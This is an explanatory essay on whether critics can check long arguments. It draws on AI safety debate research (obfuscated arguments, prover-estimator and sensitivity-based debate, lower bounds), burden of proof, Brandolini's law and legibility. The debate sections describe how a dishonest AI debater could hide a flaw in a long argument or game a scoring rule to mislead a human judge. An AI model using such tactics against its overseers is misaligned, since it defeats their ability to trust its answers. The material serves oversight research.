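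Suppose an argument has a million directly checkable claims, and its conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of them are false. Checking 300 claims at random would expose a false conclusion about 95% of the time. But if one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Some cumulative arguments are robust to a small share of false claims, but a long conjunctive argument is not.

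This result is much more modest than the theorems about perfect debate suggested. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time calculations, Barnes and Christiano think debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the judge may toss coins. So the arguer again has to supply the whole case in a form short enough to check. A reader of their post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

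The restriction matters because experts know much that they can't spell out. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident about many questions, but could justify that confidence for far fewer of them by writing, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, often trusting them because those concepts have worked before. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't. That feeling may be reliable, but the evidence for it is a long history of solved problems that the physicist mostly can't recall.

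The same gap makes it hard to expose obfuscated arguments. Another reader suggested that the two sides debate whether an argument is obfuscated when the honest debater suspects it is. The answer was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate.

### When the judge runs out of time

The true answer can also lose when the debaters know everything. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which the world is a list of facts and each debater can reveal only a limited number of them. The debaters can't lie, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, the honest side can reveal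 them all and the judge will get it right. If it depends on more, the debate can go wrong, and Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which this can happen.

Some debate questions are unfair to one side. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether ten switches are all on. Each switch has a 50% chance of being on, and each debater can reveal five. If all ten are on, the honest debater reveals five of them and the dishonest debater talks about something else. The judge has to guess about the other five, so the chance that all ten are on looks like 1 in 32. If one switch had been off, an honest critic could have settled the question by revealing it. A critic can refute a false conjunctive argument by showing that one part is false, but this asymmetry hurts people defending a true one, because they have to show that every part is true.

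On other questions, the judge learns almost nothing until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of the ten switches are on, a judge who has seen nine of them still thinks both answers are equally likely. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be off, each one that turns out to be on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last has a large advantage.

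A critic can use the third kind of question to stall. In Ana's case, the critic might point out that the railway workers had called a strike for today. Her friend replies that they cancelled it last night. Neither fact was likely in advance, and together they leave the argument unchanged, but the friend has had to use a turn to answer. If it takes five facts to show that the strike is off, one remark from the critic uses up five replies. A judge with limited patience may stop listening before the friend gets back to the main argument.

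Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. They also show that the order makes no difference when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer. Each side then does best by presenting its strongest evidence first, and any remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present.

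Kovařík and Carey's model doesn't allow general claims, which real debaters can make. A debater who could say "all ten switches are on" could challenge the opponent to name one that is off, and would win in a single round if the opponent couldn't. Kovařík and Carey expect that such claims would often save time. But the opponent's failure to name a switch is good evidence only if the opponent could have found one that was off, and an obfuscated argument prevents opponents from finding the flaw.

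### Whether such arguments arise in practice

The evidence that people can easily make obfuscated arguments is fairly thin. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the experiments hadn't robustly shown it. The team had come up with several of these arguments and judged from looking them over that a person could get good at making them with practice. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. So the physics examples show that the people involved found certain flaws hard to locate, but not how often an expert new to the arguments would fail to find them.

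Whether a flaw can be hidden may also depend on the subject. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look a bit fishy, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the arguer has to spread the probability of error thinly over many claims, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard in many other cases, perhaps recognisably so. The reply was that weaker versions of the problem are probably common. For instance, an arguer asked for the best option of some kind can offer the best one found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. But a critic with more time can often win such a dispute by finding the better option.

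Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem when skilled debaters argued about short stories that the judge hadn't read. But unlike in the earlier debates, the debaters could quote the story, answer the judge's questions, and write freely instead of splitting their arguments into subclaims. The stories also averaged only about 28,000 characters, and both debaters had read the whole text. Barnes and Christiano expect critics to be able to search arguments this small, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. Michael and colleagues add that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters didn't discover.

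The problem was still open in 2025. That year, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called ways around it an area of active research, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids it if arguments are stable enough. Michael and colleagues mention a more cautious fallback, in which the judge decides a debate only when one side has proved its case. Obfuscated arguments would then no longer win debates, but the judge could not accept an answer just because a capable opponent had failed to refute it.

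## The view that the arguer must make the argument checkable

People who hold the third view think the other two leave critics with work that belongs to the arguer. When an argument is too long or tangled for critics to find its flaws, people who hold this view ask the arguer to set it out so that others can check it, and they don't accept it until then. Their case starts from the effort it takes to make an argument and to refute one.

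### What a refutation costs

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now called Brandolini's law. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845. He wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete.

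An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and there is little evidence for that number. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and says it is sometimes wrong. The ratio can be much higher in individual cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, checked a YouTube video about COVID-19 by a pineapple importer, and said it had taken 15 minutes to make and three days to check. At eight hours a day, that is a ratio of 96 to 1. But Yates also had to write an article people would want to read, and people tend to repeat stories like this because the numbers are extreme.

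Larger studies have measured how long debunking takes and how many tweets attempt it. First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* describes one in which false rumours on Twitter took about 14 hours to debunk, while true ones were often settled within two. Another found a lag of about 13 hours between misinformation and the fact-checks that answered it. These delays don't measure effort, since a fact-checker may not have heard of the rumour for most of that time. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) counted tweets about COVID-19 and found about as many against the false claims about 5G as for them. This need not contradict Brandolini, because ordinary users' tweets that cited no professional fact-check outnumbered those that did several times over, and tweeting that a claim is false takes no more effort than tweeting the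 claim.

The law is most plausible when one side can make many claims in a row. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who campaigned for the teaching of evolution, named this the "Gish Gallop" in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), after Duane Gish, who debated evolution on behalf of the Institute for Creation Research. She complained that creationists in these debates could talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make far more false claims than anyone could answer.

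One of Scott's examples is a creationist who says that even the biologist Stephen Jay Gould admits that the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but the opponent has to explain that Gould was talking about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a claim isn't true just because a famous scientist makes it. Even if the opponent answers several points like this, the audience remembers the ones that went unanswered.

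Scott's remedy was a format in which one side speaks for ten minutes on a single agreed topic, the other replies for five, and the first gets two more. Then they swap roles. According to Scott, the Institute refused to debate whenever anyone offered these terms. Scott was not a neutral observer, but the format limits how many claims either side can leave the other to answer, regardless of who is right about evolution.

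### Cheap to show, expensive to find

Finding a flaw, showing it to others and answering many separate arguments can take very different amounts of effort. Brandolini's law, which says that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it, may therefore be compatible with the fact that a single counterexample can refute a general claim.

Suppose a speaker makes thirty claims in thirty minutes. A critic needs four minutes to check each claim and, if it is false, three more to explain why.

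If the thirty claims form a conjunctive argument and exactly one is false, the critic can stop after finding it. Checking in random order, the critic will need 15.5 checks on average, which take 62 minutes. Explaining the flaw to the audience takes another three minutes, so the critic spends 65 minutes in total, about twice the length of the speech, but the audience has to listen only to the explanation.

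Suppose the speaker gives thirty separate arguments for the same conclusion, each resting on one false claim. The critic needs seven minutes to check and answer each one, or 210 minutes in total. A critic who already knows all the answers can skip the checking but still needs 90 minutes to explain them. If that critic has only thirty minutes to reply, twenty of the arguments will go unanswered.

Popper's asymmetry is about how little it takes to show a flaw, while Brandolini's law is mostly about the work of finding flaws and answering many of them. For example, the flaw in Kempe's proof took eleven years to find, though it could be shown in minutes.

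Refuting arguments takes less work when critics can reuse their answers. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, often receives supposed solutions to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. In Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), Fortnow says that in one common kind of paper, the author argues that the two classes differ because a fast program would have to search a huge number of possible solutions. He can answer all of these papers by pointing out that a proof can't assume anything about how the program works. Other authors claim to have a fast algorithm for a hard problem, but have tried it only on small cases. Fortnow usually asks them to use it to factor large numbers or mine some bitcoin. This should be easy if the algorithm works, and if it doesn't, Fortnow doesn't have to look for the mistake.

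### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof is a rule about which side loses if a question stays undecided. Modern theories of it usually start with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook on rhetoric. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, explain that for Whately, a presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it. The presumption doesn't make the claim probable. Whately thought there were presumptions in favour of an accused person's innocence and existing institutions, and against anything contrary to prevailing opinion.

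Presumptions can also conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but Whately suggests replying that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders should have to show it is necessary. Godden and Walton object that when presumptions conflict, Whately offers little besides common sense for deciding between them.

Whately also warned people not to take on a burden that belongs to the other side. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) repeats Whately's comparison with an army that could hold its fort but marches out and loses in the open field. Heawood avoided this mistake by attacking only Kempe's method and not attempting the hopeless task of finding a map that needed five colours.

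The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that the main burden of proof stays with the side that opened the discussion. Walton adds that smaller burdens can move back and forth. Ana's friend claims that Ana can get to the wedding, so the friend has the main burden throughout. If a critic asks whether the train is running, the friend has to give a reason to think so. But if the critic says that the railway workers are on strike, the critic has to support that claim. Once the critic produces a news report, the friend has to respond. If they never find out whether the strike is on, the friend has failed to show that Ana can get there, although Ana may still arrive on time.

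Courts have similar rules. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go. In most civil cases, the side with the stronger evidence wins. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) explains that the burden of persuading the court stays with one side throughout the trial, but the burden of producing evidence on a particular point can shift.

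Outside court, nobody enforces rules about the burden of proof. The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick pointed out in 1884 that people who ignore their burden face no penalty except that their claim remains untested and an inquiring audience remains unconvinced. Those who think arguers must make their arguments checkable consider that penalty sufficient.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that theorists had been too quick to carry the legal idea over to ordinary argument. A court has to reach a decision. People in a discussion often just want to know how strongly to believe something, and in that case the evidence doesn't have to reach any particular threshold. Hahn and Oaksford treat arguments as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of a claim, as Bayes' theorem prescribes. A threshold becomes important when somebody has to act, and it then depends on the stakes. Suppose that,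 compared with doing nothing, acting on a claim gains b if the claim is true and loses c if it is false. If the claim has probability p, acting is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (b + c)

The same report can meet the burden of proof for one purpose and fall far short of it for another. For example, a 300-page report might argue that a dam is safe. If letting people live below the dam gains 1 when the report is right and loses 999 when it is wrong, officials should be more than 99.9% sure the report is right before they allow it. An engineer who spends another day on the report might gain 4 if it is right and lose 1 if it is wrong, so being more than 20% sure is enough to justify the extra day.

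Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* applies this kind of reasoning to the courts. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful behaviour but also discourages harmless behaviour that might look bad in court. Kaplow concludes that the best standard depends on almost none of the considerations behind traditional standards.

Macagno and Walton reply to Hahn and Oaksford that trials and everyday arguments still have a common structure. In their example, from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, A wants M to invest in a property and B is against it. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money, so A loses even if B says nothing. Wigmore called this "the risk of nonpersuasion". Someone who sends a long argument to a busy reader is in A's position, because a reader who does nothing won't accept the conclusion.

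### Why the arguer should do the work

In its strongest form, the view is that critics don't have to refute an argument that is too tangled to check, and that the arguer should first make it checkable. The tangle doesn't mean that the conclusion is false, or even that critics should doubt it more than before.

One reason is efficiency, since the arguer usually knows best which claims the conclusion depends on. If an author spends twenty hours making an argument clearer and each of a hundred readers saves two hours, that saves 180 hours overall. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish having to possess evidence from having to supply it. People who say that dinosaurs are extinct don't normally have to explain how they know, but somebody who denies it should give a reason. Aijaz and colleagues argue that it often helps to make one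 side supply more evidence, even when everyone cares only about the truth, because time for discussion is limited.

Another reason is that unclear arguments can take a lot of work to answer even when they are short. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, uses the term "epistemic legibility" for how easy it is to see what a conclusion depends on and how to check it. A figure for England's GDP in 1700 is legible, even if wrong, when it comes with a method and a source, while "Historically, England was rich" is not. A critic can dispute a stated reason for a belief, but if no reason is given, the critic has to imagine every possible one and answer them all.

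Elizabeth gives the example of American and international health authorities, who claimed early in the pandemic that COVID-19 wasn't airborne because the particles carrying it were larger than 5 microns. Elizabeth could find no justification for this claim in their publications. A researcher eventually spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the 5-micron figure, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis, a disease that has to get deeper into the lungs than most. If the authorities had cited a source, critics could have seen the problem much sooner.

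Clear writers get more objections because they are easier to argue with, while critics tend to leave vague writers alone. Elizabeth calls this a tax on legibility. Readers who treat every unrefuted argument as a success add to the incentive to be vague. If they instead wait for a version they can check, a tangled argument gains nothing from being hard to attack.

However, this rule would also hold back sound arguments that nobody has yet managed to put in a checkable form.

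### Deciding what not to read

Even deciding whether an argument is checkable takes time, so people who receive many arguments need a way to turn most of them down. In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a paper that claimed to solve a well-known problem about networks. He hadn't read it, and replied that reading all such papers would leave no time for anything else. Three commenters said the paper looked good, but it had a bug, and its author withdrew the claim.

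This led Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, to ask how someone could decide in ten minutes or less whether such a paper was worth reading. Some signs are superficial, such as not using TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. Others come close to refuting the paper. If its method would also prove something false, or its result contradicts a known theorem, the paper must contain a mistake. Aaronson once spent four months proving that a certain kind of algorithm couldn't exist, and later used the result to reject papers without reading them.

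Techniques that seem too weak for the problem are the sign Aaronson finds hardest to apply, but they are often decisive. Suppose a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are now in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and can't immediately prove your friend wrong, but you are probably in Chinatown, because a car can't get from Boston to Beijing in twenty minutes.

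Aaronson guesses that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but a reader would also need to know how often it flags correct ones. He names David Deutsch and Lov Grover as researchers whose real breakthroughs would have failed the test. He also says that a paper can fail several of his ten tests and still be right, or pass them all and be wrong.

Sometimes experts have to read the paper. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P and NP are different. According to Aaronson's follow-up, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), researchers who studied the paper worked out within days why it failed. They found that its general approach couldn't separate hard problems from much easier ones, and that a more technical part also had serious flaws.

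Most people can't do this in most fields. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a friend who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander thinks they may be better off without it. When he read books of fringe ancient history, he found them convincing, then found their critics just as convincing, and then the replies to the critics. If false arguments in a field convince you as easily as true ones, being convinced is not evidence that an argument is true. Alexander therefore accepts what most historians say about ancient history, even when he can't answer an argument against it. A reader can apply this rule without looking at the paper, whereas Aaronson's signs require at least a glance. But a reader who follows it will also ignore the occasional outsider who is right.

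AI has made arguments easier both to produce and to check, and it isn't obvious whether arguers or critics gain more. In April 2025 Fortnow reported receiving seven supposed solutions to P versus NP in two weeks, up from about one a month. Fortnow didn't know why, and such a short burst is weak evidence about AI. Fortnow advises authors to ask an AI system for a critical review before they contact an expert, which makes the arguer responsible for the first check.

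One author replied in the comments that ChatGPT had reviewed his proof and found no logical errors, and that a proof-checking program had verified it. Another reader looked at the file and found that the theorem labelled "P_not_equal_NP" was only the statement "True", which has a one-line proof. The same reader also objected to the written proof, then realised that the objection didn't work as stated and had to post a corrected one. The AI review didn't help, and an expert still had to spend time showing what was wrong.

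AI systems have become much better at reviewing and at mathematics since then. Readers can no longer assume an argument is bad just because it took little effort to produce, so it is more important that arguments be easy to check.

### Complicated truths and easy doubts

Some true claims are hard to argue simply. Eugenie Scott complained that evolution draws on so many sciences that nobody can explain it quickly, while an opponent only has to say that it didn't happen. If audiences always preferred the case that was easier to follow, Gish would have won. Defenders of the rule can answer that a long argument is still checkable if its parts are clear. But this doesn't help experts whose judgement rests on experience they can't spell out. If they fail to give a checkable argument, that is only weak evidence that they are wrong. Elizabeth also warns that when people demand too much legibility,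 they throw out things that are valuable but hard to explain.

Readers can also use the rule as an excuse to dismiss a conclusion they dislike, by saying that the argument for it isn't clear enough. Experts may be especially tempted to do this. Whately thought that people should usually defer to experts, but that experts are biased towards whatever makes them look superior to everyone else. Aaronson worries about being remembered as the reactionary who failed to recognise another self-taught talent like the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, but also about spending a lifetime correcting the work of cranks.

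A reader can reduce this danger by making the refusal checkable too. The reader can name the first step that doesn't seem to follow and stop there, instead of calling the whole argument unclear. If the author fixes that step, the reader goes on to the next problem, perhaps up to a limit of three. This takes much less time than a full review, but it gives the author something to work on and lets other people judge whether the complaint is fair.

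Doubting also takes little effort, since a critic can say of any long proof that it must have a mistake somewhere. Macagno and Walton distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a claim to prove, from a dissent, in which one side only questions the other's. A critic who says "I don't see why step 40 follows" is dissenting and has nothing to prove, but one who says "this proof is wrong" has made a claim and needs to support it. Showing that the same reasoning proves something false would be enough, even if the critic can't locate the flaw.

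In 2017 Norbert Blum claimed to have proved that P and NP are different. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reports that Aaronson offered to bet $200,000 that the proof wouldn't survive. The bet showed that Aaronson's doubt was serious, because he stood to lose a lot of money, but it gave Blum nothing to correct. Alexander Razborov, whose earlier work Blum had built on, reportedly offered a more useful criticism, which was that Blum's main argument contradicted a key assumption in that work. Blum could answer this objection and other mathematicians could check it, unlike a general suspicion that the proof was too good to be true.

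## Which arguments have flaws that can be found cheaply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how little of a debate a judge has to read, but they didn't count the work Bob does to find the flaw. The main worry about obfuscated arguments is how much work that search takes. Since 2023, computer scientists have devised three sets of rules under which a critic with limited computing power can still win, though each set involves a trade-off.

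### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, call a debate doubly efficient if the judge does very little work and the honest debater does not much more than it would take to solve the problem alone. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of pooling the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, throw out any with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and do the statistics. Somebody has to judge whether each flaw is "clear", perhaps thousands of times. The debate goes like this:

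1. Alice carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a human would say about each study.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the analysis. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because Bob can check each step himself and finds any flaw in one reading.

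These rules also handle the randomness that Irving and colleagues could not handle in 2018, when a dishonest debater could choose the noise in a simulation. Alice must now state the probability of each outcome, which Bob can challenge. The two debaters then toss a coin together to decide the outcome, so Alice can't choose it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked their theorem for this case with the proof checker Lean.

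Making an argument's flaws easy to find makes the argument longer. A programmer defending a large code change would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system that has learned a shortcut from its training data may need an even longer argument, because one that a human could judge might be as long as the data.

A two-level debate would be much shorter than the full argument. If Alice's reasoning has a thousand steps and each would take a thousand more to explain to a human, the full argument has a million steps. If she writes out the first thousand and then explains only the one Bob picks, she writes two thousand. But this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, since she can fill the first level with claims that neither of them can check.

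One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she bluffs, he can prove it. However, Bob has to invent problems that look just like the original and whose answers he knows, and for some problems this is infeasible.

### Making the arguer find the critic's mistake

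The second set of rules, prover-estimator debate, doesn't ask Bob to find the flaw at all. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's number for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

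Alice takes points from Bob if she is right about the direction of his error, and loses points if she is wrong. In the last round, the judge's verdict decides whether she is right. In earlier rounds, the judge only checks whether Bob's numbers for the subclaims are consistent with the number he gave for the claim above them.

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false one and had a 1% chance of succeeding. Under the new rules, he only has to say that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says his number is too low, 99 times out of 100 the subclaim is true and she wins 0.01 points, but once in 100 it is false and she loses 0.99. On average she wins nothing, and she does no better by saying his number is too high.

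So an arguer who doesn't know where the flaw is can't gain by hiding it. If Alice did know, she could pick one of the 99 true subclaims and win 0.01 points every time. When a reader raised this possibility, Irving replied that the rules work only if Bob knows whatever Alice knows. This is plausible if they are copies of the same AI system and Bob can see Alice's reasoning, but not if Alice is a much stronger system. A reviewer seldom knows everything the author knows.

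An honest Alice also has to be able to win. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and together prove her claim, but Bob insists that the claim is false. He can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives each subclaim a 0.99 probability of being true, which is consistent with his answer on the claim. He is completely wrong about the claim but off by only 0.01 on each subclaim. If he does the same in the next round, he will be off by only 0.0001. By the time the judge decides anything, Bob's error is too small for him to lose much.

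Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require honest arguments to be stable. In the corrected version of the theory, a number, ρ, measures an argument's stability. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are each off by at most some small amount, his probability for the claim can be off by at most ρ times that amount without his probabilities becoming inconsistent. The argument above has a ρ of 100, because errors of 0.01 were enough to hide an error of 1. With a ρ of 4, Bob would have to be off by at least 0.25 on some subclaim to hide the same error, and Alice could pick that subclaim. The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes up for Bob's errors shrinking.

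Stability is needed only so that honest arguers can win. Dishonest ones fail on average whether or not their arguments are stable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this only on average over many questions, so a judge can't be sure about any single debate. They show that a good enough Bob exists for any given Alice, but their method for finding him can't be run in practice because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him instead. The bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion when q is ten.

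### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, was wrong. Three researchers, including Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

In the first version, Bob gave his probabilities one at a time. After he gave one for the first subclaim, a random draw with that probability determined whether to treat the subclaim as true, and his probability for the second subclaim could depend on the result. If Alice picked the second subclaim, he had to defend this conditional probability.

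The coin-toss trick from 2020 shows why this is a problem. Alice defends a false statement F by claiming "A" and "if A, then F", where A is 50% likely to be true. Exactly one of the claims is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives A 50%. If A is drawn as true, the second claim must be false, so Bob gives it 0%. But the draw isn't evidence about whether A is true, so the second claim is still 50% likely to be true. Alice picks it, says Bob's number is too low, and wins half a point on average without knowing whether A is true. Bob could avoid this by giving both claims 50% regardless of the draw, but then both would be drawn as true a quarter of the time, which is inconsistent with his view that F is false because the two claims together imply F.

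The corrected rules use marginal probabilities, which are the overall chances that each subclaim is true. Bob can say that exactly one of the two subclaims is false and give each a 50% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, and Alice can't beat them without knowing something about A.

The definition of stability changed too. In the first version, an error had to shrink as it passed from the subclaims to the claim. Now it may grow by a factor of ρ, but a larger ρ requires more debates to tell honest arguers from dishonest ones, about ρ^d for a debate of d rounds.

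### Letting the critic object to sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed simpler rules for the same class of arguments. The two sides agree in advance how the subclaims determine the claim. Alice then lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. If he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, in a way that depends on the structure of the argument, and they continue with that one.

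In the paper's example, an AI system has done social science research and needs to defend a statistical assumption. Both sides agree that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support it. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. If Bob picks one of the 66 claims at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a lie. Ten random picks would include at least one lie about 94% of the time.

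If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single lie is enough to turn a minority into a majority. Checking one paper at random would catch that lie only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument instead.

Here ρ can be calculated from the structure of the argument alone. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false answers form one of these sets, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a subclaim she answered falsely.

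With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, because it takes 17 reversals to overturn the majority. The total, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is close to the value of 4 that Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. In a conjunctive argument, every subclaim needs a weight of 1, so ρ equals q, the number of subclaims. Mixed arguments fall in between. If the conclusion requires a majority of the papers and one crucial premise, the premise gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9.

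If the papers themselves need checking, Alice has to defend the chosen one with further subclaims. After d rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of having caught her, so they need to repeat the debate about ρ^d times, or three times that to catch her with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean looking at q^d claims. With 99 subclaims for every claim, the numbers are:

| Kind of argument | ρ | ρ^d for d = 1 | ρ^d for d = 2 | ρ^d for d = 3 |
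|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds said to support the claim | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 said to support it | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 99 | 9,801 | 970,299 |

The last row is the same as q^d, so these rules save nothing on a purely conjunctive argument. Splitting it differently doesn't help. A chain of a thousand steps can be cut in half ten times, but if Bob can't tell which half contains the flaw, he has to guess each time, and he will guess right all ten times only about once in a thousand tries.

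Bob can still find flaws in short conjunctive arguments with few debates. Ana's argument that she can get to the wedding has three subclaims at the top level, so its ρ is only 3 there. But if every claim rested on three others for ten levels, Bob would need tens of thousands of debates.

The new rules have two advantages over prover-estimator debate. They work for every individual question rather than on average, and Bob has one strategy that works against any Alice, which doesn't require him to have an opinion about which subclaims are true. Like prover-estimator debate, though, they require an honest Alice to be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

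### Why better rules won't help by themselves

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better on the same arguments. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole argument tree and may ask for human judgements about the claims at the bottom. If every step of the argument has a ρ of at least some value, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least

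0.9 × ρ^d

judgements. For the argument in the last row of the table, with three levels, that is more than 870,000.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the conclusion is true. In the other, a few of the bottom claims have different answers and the conclusion is false. If ρ is large, we can always choose those claims so that the checker probably won't ask about any of them. If it doesn't, the two worlds look exactly the same to it.

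The first two views about long arguments differ here, because a critic who can tell which branch is false needs only d rounds, whatever the value of ρ, while a critic who has to search needs about ρ^d attempts. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't remove this work. The judge makes only one human judgement, but the debaters have to work through all q^d claims.

The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn whether a claim is true is to ask about it. It also assumes that the bottom claims are all different questions. The black-box assumption is a strong one, because understanding a subject often lets people rule out many claims at once. Someone who knows that energy is conserved can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without checking its gears.

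Complexity theorists have much stronger methods for problems where they can see how each answer is produced, but Li and colleagues doubt that these methods will work for human judgement. For example, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that the judge has to look up only one answer if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, whose value at any point is tied to its values elsewhere. A database can be put in this form, but nobody knows how to do the same with human judgement.

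Chen and colleagues also show that a stable argument may not need a critic. If a conclusion would still hold if any 1% of the answers behind it were wrong, the judge can check a few hundred of those answers at random. The arguer has to commit to all the answers beforehand, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues see not needing a critic as an advantage over debate, which needs two equally capable debaters, at least one of them honest. Their rules cover different cases from those of Li and colleagues, but both rely on stability to keep the number of checks small.

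### Correct arguments that lose

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice still loses, because Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat such an argument by spreading small doubts across the subclaims. Both sets of rules protect the judge from obfuscated arguments in a way that also rejects some correct ones. Their false alarm rate on correct but unstable arguments could be close to 100%.

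Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when the subclaims depend on fuzzy human judgement. If people are right about each subclaim 99% of the time, an argument that requires a hundred independent judgements to all be right deserves little confidence, even if it happens to be correct. But this reasoning doesn't apply to mathematics, where each step can be much more certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems are either precise enough for a computer to check or loose enough to have stable arguments.

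The papers' own examples suggest that a single error can ruin many arguments. The paper on doubly-efficient debate starts with legal contracts, and points out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Chen and colleagues also use contracts as an example where every passage has to be correct, but then assume that the conclusion survives a small share of wrong answers. That assumption fails for a contract with one disastrous clause or a program with one serious security bug. Contracts and programs are in ordinary use and people badly want to check them, but they are neither pure mathematics nor collections of loosely related evidence.

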